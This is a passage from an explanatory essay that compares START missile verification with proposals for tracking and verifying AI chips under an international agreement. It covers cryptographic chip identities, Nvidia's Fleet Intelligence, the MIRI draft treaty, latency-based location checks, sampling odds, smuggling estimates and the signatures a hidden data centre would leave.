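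The negotiators had left this gap partly because they believed that a complete nuclear fuel cycle was too difficult for most countries to build alone, and that intelligence agencies would find any secret plant. Experts now make much the same argument about secret fabs. They may be right for the next few years, as the negotiators were at first about nuclear technology, but an agreement could last for decades. After Iraq, the IAEA gained stronger powers to look for undeclared sites, but each country had to accept them separately, and many took years. A chip agreement would do better to include such powers from the start.

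Baker expected the cost of inspections to be bearable. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year, and there are far fewer advanced fabs than that. But he assumed that inspectors could measure a fab's output without stopping production, and he warned that the cost could otherwise be much higher.

He later led a study that puts much less weight on the factory. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute, propose six largely independent layers of checks:

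| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips keep a record of what they have done | Severe security problems, including suppliers that nobody can fully trust |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Measurements such as power use show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems |
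| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Hard for other countries to verify |

None of the six is a monitoring post at a factory gate. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that six of the eight proposals included some way of tracking chip production, but only three included inspections of fabs. The RAND study is among those that track production without inspecting fabs. It focuses on what known chips are doing and whether any large data centres are hidden.

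Several independent layers of verification could compensate for an imperfect count at the factory. If 10,000 chips went missing, people would still have to install and run them, and an engineer might talk. But the RAND study acknowledges that a determined government could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and that the effectiveness of the human layers is unclear. The study also claims that any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself, but given these limits, that is a research goal that has not yet been tested.

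The built-in features also depend on the factory, because a fab could make chips with a hidden flaw that lets the owner falsify the chips' records. Scher and Thiergart propose that international experts examine the designs and test a few randomly chosen chips from production. Random testing suits this job because the inspectors are looking for altered chips among those they can see.

START limited the missiles themselves, so once inspectors had counted an SS-25 at the gate, they did not need to know what its owner meant to do with it. An AI agreement might let a chip's owner use it to answer customers' questions but not for a very large training run, and inspectors at the factory gate could not tell from the chip which use was planned.

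## Following AI chips after they leave the factory

Under START, a missile that had left Votkinsk had a number, its launcher had a home base, and the other side could ask to see the launcher in the open. Governments could track AI chips in a similar way, and companies already do some of this. Most of the tracking that exists in late 2026 supports American export controls, which are meant to keep advanced chips away from China. A treaty would be harder to enforce, because the cheater could be a government that controls the data centre, its staff and the local police.

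### Serial numbers and signatures

An inspector can read a chip's serial number and look it up in a list, as with the production number on an SS-25. The manufacturer assigns the number, so an owner who wants another valid one has to get help from the factory or copy an existing number, which is easy if the number is printed.

Newer chips have a cryptographic identity, which is harder to copy. The manufacturer puts a secret key, a very long number, inside the chip and issues a certificate for a matching public key. To test the chip, an inspector sends it a random number, and the chip uses the secret key to compute a signature for that number. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but producing one requires the secret key. An old reply can't be reused because the inspector sends a different number each time. Fetter and Garwin's electronic tag for missiles, with its list of secret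 numbers, was based on much the same idea.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners of its data-centre chips, can already confirm the identity of some of those chips. A program on the server collects measurements of each chip's software and settings, signed with a certificate stored on the chip. An Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, every day or on request. These checks work only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the condition of the H100 and H200, which are from the older Hopper generation, but cannot confirm their identity this way.

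The method depends on the key staying secret. Someone who extracted it could load it into a cheap computer, leave that computer in the data centre to answer questions, and take the real chip elsewhere. A foreign government would also have to trust the manufacturer. The Chinese government might well ask whether an American company, or American intelligence, had kept copies of the keys.

A signature identifies a chip but not its holder. Chain-of-custody records identify the holder by listing every handover, from the factory to the server maker, the distributor, the data centre and the scrap dealer. The most detailed proposal for such records is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. The institute believes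 that AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone, so the draft is much stricter than most.

Under the draft, a government would have to announce any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead. The treaty's technical body would have to approve the transfer, and inspectors could watch it. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. START had a similar rule for canisters. For chips, the rule would remove a government's easiest excuse for a shortage, which is that the missing chips had failed and been thrown away.

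### Gathering chips in declared buildings

The draft would confine chips more tightly than START confined launchers. It covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, all these clusters would have to be in buildings that their governments had declared and inspectors could enter. Each government would also hand over a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Large data centres could presumably stay where they were once their governments had declared them, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips.

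The limit of 16 follows from the amount of training the draft permits. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Sixteen H100s running at full speed, in the 16-bit arithmetic that the draft uses as its standard, would reach the banned level after:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years

At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, they would need five years. The smallest unmonitored clusters would therefore be nearly useless for a forbidden run unless their owner connected many of them. The draft bans connecting them and also bans rotating chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

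START let launchers move around because a missile at a known location would be an easy target. Scher and colleagues want chips to stay at known locations partly so that, if a government broke the agreement, the others could disable its data centres more easily. This might deter cheating, but a government that feared a war would hesitate to put all its AI computing where a rival could reach it. Disclosing the biggest sites would add less risk, since foreign intelligence agencies probably already know where they are.

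Private ownership would also be an obstacle. The Soviet army owned its SS-25s and could park them wherever the treaty required, but most AI chips belong to companies that use them to earn money. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take chips under its power to seize private property for public use, but it would have to pay for them. They also concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

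Current law comes closest to confining AI chips by restricting exports to certain countries. Under an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. The rule exempts customers with headquarters in the United States if the exporter reports the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The licence requirement does not keep the chips in a particular building after export.

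### Checking where a chip is

START's displays let each side count launchers by satellite without an inspector at the base. The closest equivalent for chips is a remote location check, which measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server at a known place. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a signed reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km. Shanghai is about 3,800 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

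The owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow one may only mean that the network is busy. The check fails if somebody has extracted the key, because a computer in Singapore could then reply for a chip in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the method's main security problem. One attraction of the check is that it may show only a chip's general location.

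Nvidia's location software was optional for customers at first, and according to Wccftech it showed the country where a chip was operating. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require Fleet Intelligence at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the service already monitored more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would keep inspecting customers' sites in person after delivery. Even if each of those chips equalled three H100s, they would make up about 2 per cent of the 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI had counted by January.

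It is hard to judge how well this works. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server data and communication delays to assess whether a chip is where it should be. But Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins or exactly how it will verify locations during audits, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. Nor has it announced penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

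Congress may soon require some form of checking. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, in a version that required exported chips to have a "security mechanism" but did not force companies to fit location tracking or a remote off-switch. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year to impose it. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which both houses still had to pass.

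The industry's trade association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, and Foster wants the bill to pass, but the company's announcement two weeks later fits his account.

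The act allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" of the buyer's premises, among other mechanisms. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, since an owner who knows the date can move things beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but START's inspectors had the same problem with launchers that left before an inspection. Chips are slower to move than a missile truck. Moving a thousand chips, housed eight to a server, would mean unplugging and loading 125 servers, which is hard in an hour but feasible overnight.

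In early December 2026 the chip measures stood as follows:

| Missile measure | Version for AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Number on each missile | Serial numbers | In use by manufacturers; no international register |
| Tag that is hard to forge | Signatures from a key in the chip | In use on Nvidia's two newest generations |
| Home base for launchers | Declared, monitored buildings | Proposal |
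| Home base for launchers | Export licences by country | American law |
| Display for satellites | Remote location checks | In use on some Nvidia chips; the Chip Security Act could extend them |
| Inspection of bases | Visits by the seller | In use by Nvidia |
| Inspection of bases | Visits by international inspectors | Proposal |

### Three hundred checks

Inspectors at a declared data centre would not have to examine every chip. Suppose the owner has declared 100,000 chips but has secretly removed 1 per cent of them, or put cheaper ones in their place. The inspectors draw 300 serial numbers at random from the register, walk to the rack where each chip should be, and ask it for a signature. The chance that at least one of the 300 is missing or wrong is:

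1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The size of the site hardly matters, because each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a problem whether the building holds ten thousand chips or a million. The odds are slightly better at a small site, because each good chip the inspectors rule out leaves a higher share of bad ones among the rest. At a site with 1,000 chips, the chance of finding at least one problem is 97 per cent. If a pair of inspectors needed ten minutes for each chip, six pairs could check the whole sample in a little over eight hours.

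To find missing chips, the inspectors must draw their sample from the register, because a sample picked from the racks would include only chips that were present. To find extra chips, they would pick some from the racks and check that their numbers were on the register. The owner would gain little by borrowing chips from another site to fill the gaps, because the borrowed chips would give the wrong signatures.

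A cheater could respond by taking fewer chips:

| Share missing | Chips missing, out of 100,000 | Chance that 300 checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3% |

A fixed percentage also becomes less reassuring as data centres grow. At a site with a million chips, 1 per cent is 10,000, the low end of what Baker assumed a serious violation would need. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 100 missing chips, inspectors would have to check about 30,000 chips, or 3 per cent of the site. Software could request signatures from all the chips every day. Inspectors would then use their visits to check whether the signatures came from real chips in the racks or from copied keys.

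Suppose the same owner has another 20,000 chips in a disused textile mill that it never declared. Their serial numbers are not on the register, so the inspectors cannot select them for a check. Whether the inspectors checked 300 chips at the declared site or all 100,000, they would not find the mill.

Factory records would help here. If they listed 120,000 chips sold to this owner and the register had only 100,000, the inspectors would know which 20,000 were missing, though not where they were. For chips sold before the treaty began, the inspectors would depend on whatever sales records the companies had kept.

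### Chips already sold

Old chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's stock, but Scher and colleagues want governments to find them because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips. Voluntary registration would not be enough, since the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding some back. The draft would have governments search for old chips using sales records, intelligence, whistleblowers, measurements of electricity use and inspections of suspected sites.

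Smuggled chips are the hardest part of the old stock to count, because the people who handled them falsified the records. The public evidence is mostly about money. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Senator Mike Rounds cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, $800 million would buy:

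800,000,000 ÷ 31,250 = 25,600 chips

If the smugglers' customers paid double, the figure would be 12,800 chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth "billions of dollars" to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At the same two prices, $2 billion would buy 64,000 or 32,000 chips. No court has yet tested the allegation, and this sum may overlap with the earlier one.

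These figures cover only the smuggling that somebody noticed. To estimate the whole trade, an analyst has to guess what share of it was noticed. If the eight networks handled half the trade, the total would be about 51,000 chips at the lower price, and if they handled a tenth, about 256,000. Even the cautious figures fall within Baker's range for a serious violation.

Legal sales could change China's stock far more. Licensing records released in November showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Nvidia later said it had halted deliveries of the chips concerned.

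The decay of untested missiles, which reassured Reagan's officials about hidden SS-20s, has no close equivalent for chips. An owner can test a hidden chip by switching it on, without any foreign satellite noticing, and can discard those that fail. Hard use does wear chips out, but it would have to do so very quickly to solve the problem. Take 10,000 hidden chips, of which 10 per cent fail each year. Suppose again that a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and that better software cuts this by a factor of three each year:

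| Years after the treaty begins | Hidden chips still working | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 9,000 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 8,100 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 7,300 | 3,700 |

By the third year, the remaining stock of chips is still about twice as large as it needs to be. Two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to offset the improvements in software. The failure rate used here is invented, but no plausible rate is close to two-thirds a year.

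For the same reason, the draft's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, and to less than one chip after three years, to give the same protection. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. They therefore want to ban much AI research as well, and to use interviews and whistleblowers to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. START needed no such controls on research, because a new scientific paper did not add warheads to a hidden SS-25.

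### Traces of a hidden data centre

A hidden data centre needs fewer people than a hidden missile force and requires no exercises, but it uses a great deal of electricity. If each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, ten thousand chips would need 14 megawatts day and night. Nearly all of that would leave the building as heat.

| Trace | Hidden missile base | Hidden data centre |
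|---|---|---|
| Construction | Shelters, fences and roads for heavy vehicles | Power lines, transformers and cooling plant, possibly at an existing factory |
| Electricity | Little | About 14 megawatts for 10,000 chips |
| Heat | Little | Constant while the chips run |
| Movement | Launchers, transporters and supply convoys | Deliveries of servers, then very little |
| People | Crews, guards and repair staff | Technicians and engineers, some of whom can work elsewhere |
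| Testing | Missile flights that other countries can detect | Runs inside the building |

Electricity use would reveal the data centre more reliably than anything at a quiet missile depot would reveal missiles, if analysts could tell what the power was for. But many legal buildings use as much. A metal smelter that normally draws 300 megawatts would need only 5 per cent more to run 10,000 chips in a side building, and its chimneys and furnaces would mask the extra heat. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures could expose a data centre that used far more power than its declared chips required, but they would not cover a smelter.

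Missiles and chips are both almost invisible in storage, but a missile can stay hidden until the day of a war, while chips have to run for weeks or months to train a large model. That gives a monitor time to notice them. Scher and Thiergart still expect tracking chips through the supply chain to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Scher and colleagues think there are probably no large secret state facilities yet, but warn that this may change once governments take the strategic value of AI more seriously.

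An owner could also divide the chips. Ten thousand chips spread across 20 buildings would need only 0.7 megawatts per building, and a group of 16 draws about as much as one fast charger for an electric car. Unlike a missile, a stock of chips remains useful when divided, because the groups can train one model together over a network. This is slower than training in one building because the groups have to exchange large amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart suggest exploiting this at declared sites by limiting connections. Inspectors could leave fast connections inside each set of, say, 128 chips and restrict the set's connections to the outside. The set could then still be used to answer users' questions but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors could not impose these limits at undeclared sites.

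People can also use chips over a network without possessing them. A company in Shanghai can rent computing power in Malaysia, and a location check will correctly show that every chip is in Malaysia. To address this, the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. Linked data centres are counted together, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's work over several sites. To apply the rule, exporters and data centre operators have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, which they cannot learn by inspecting the chips.
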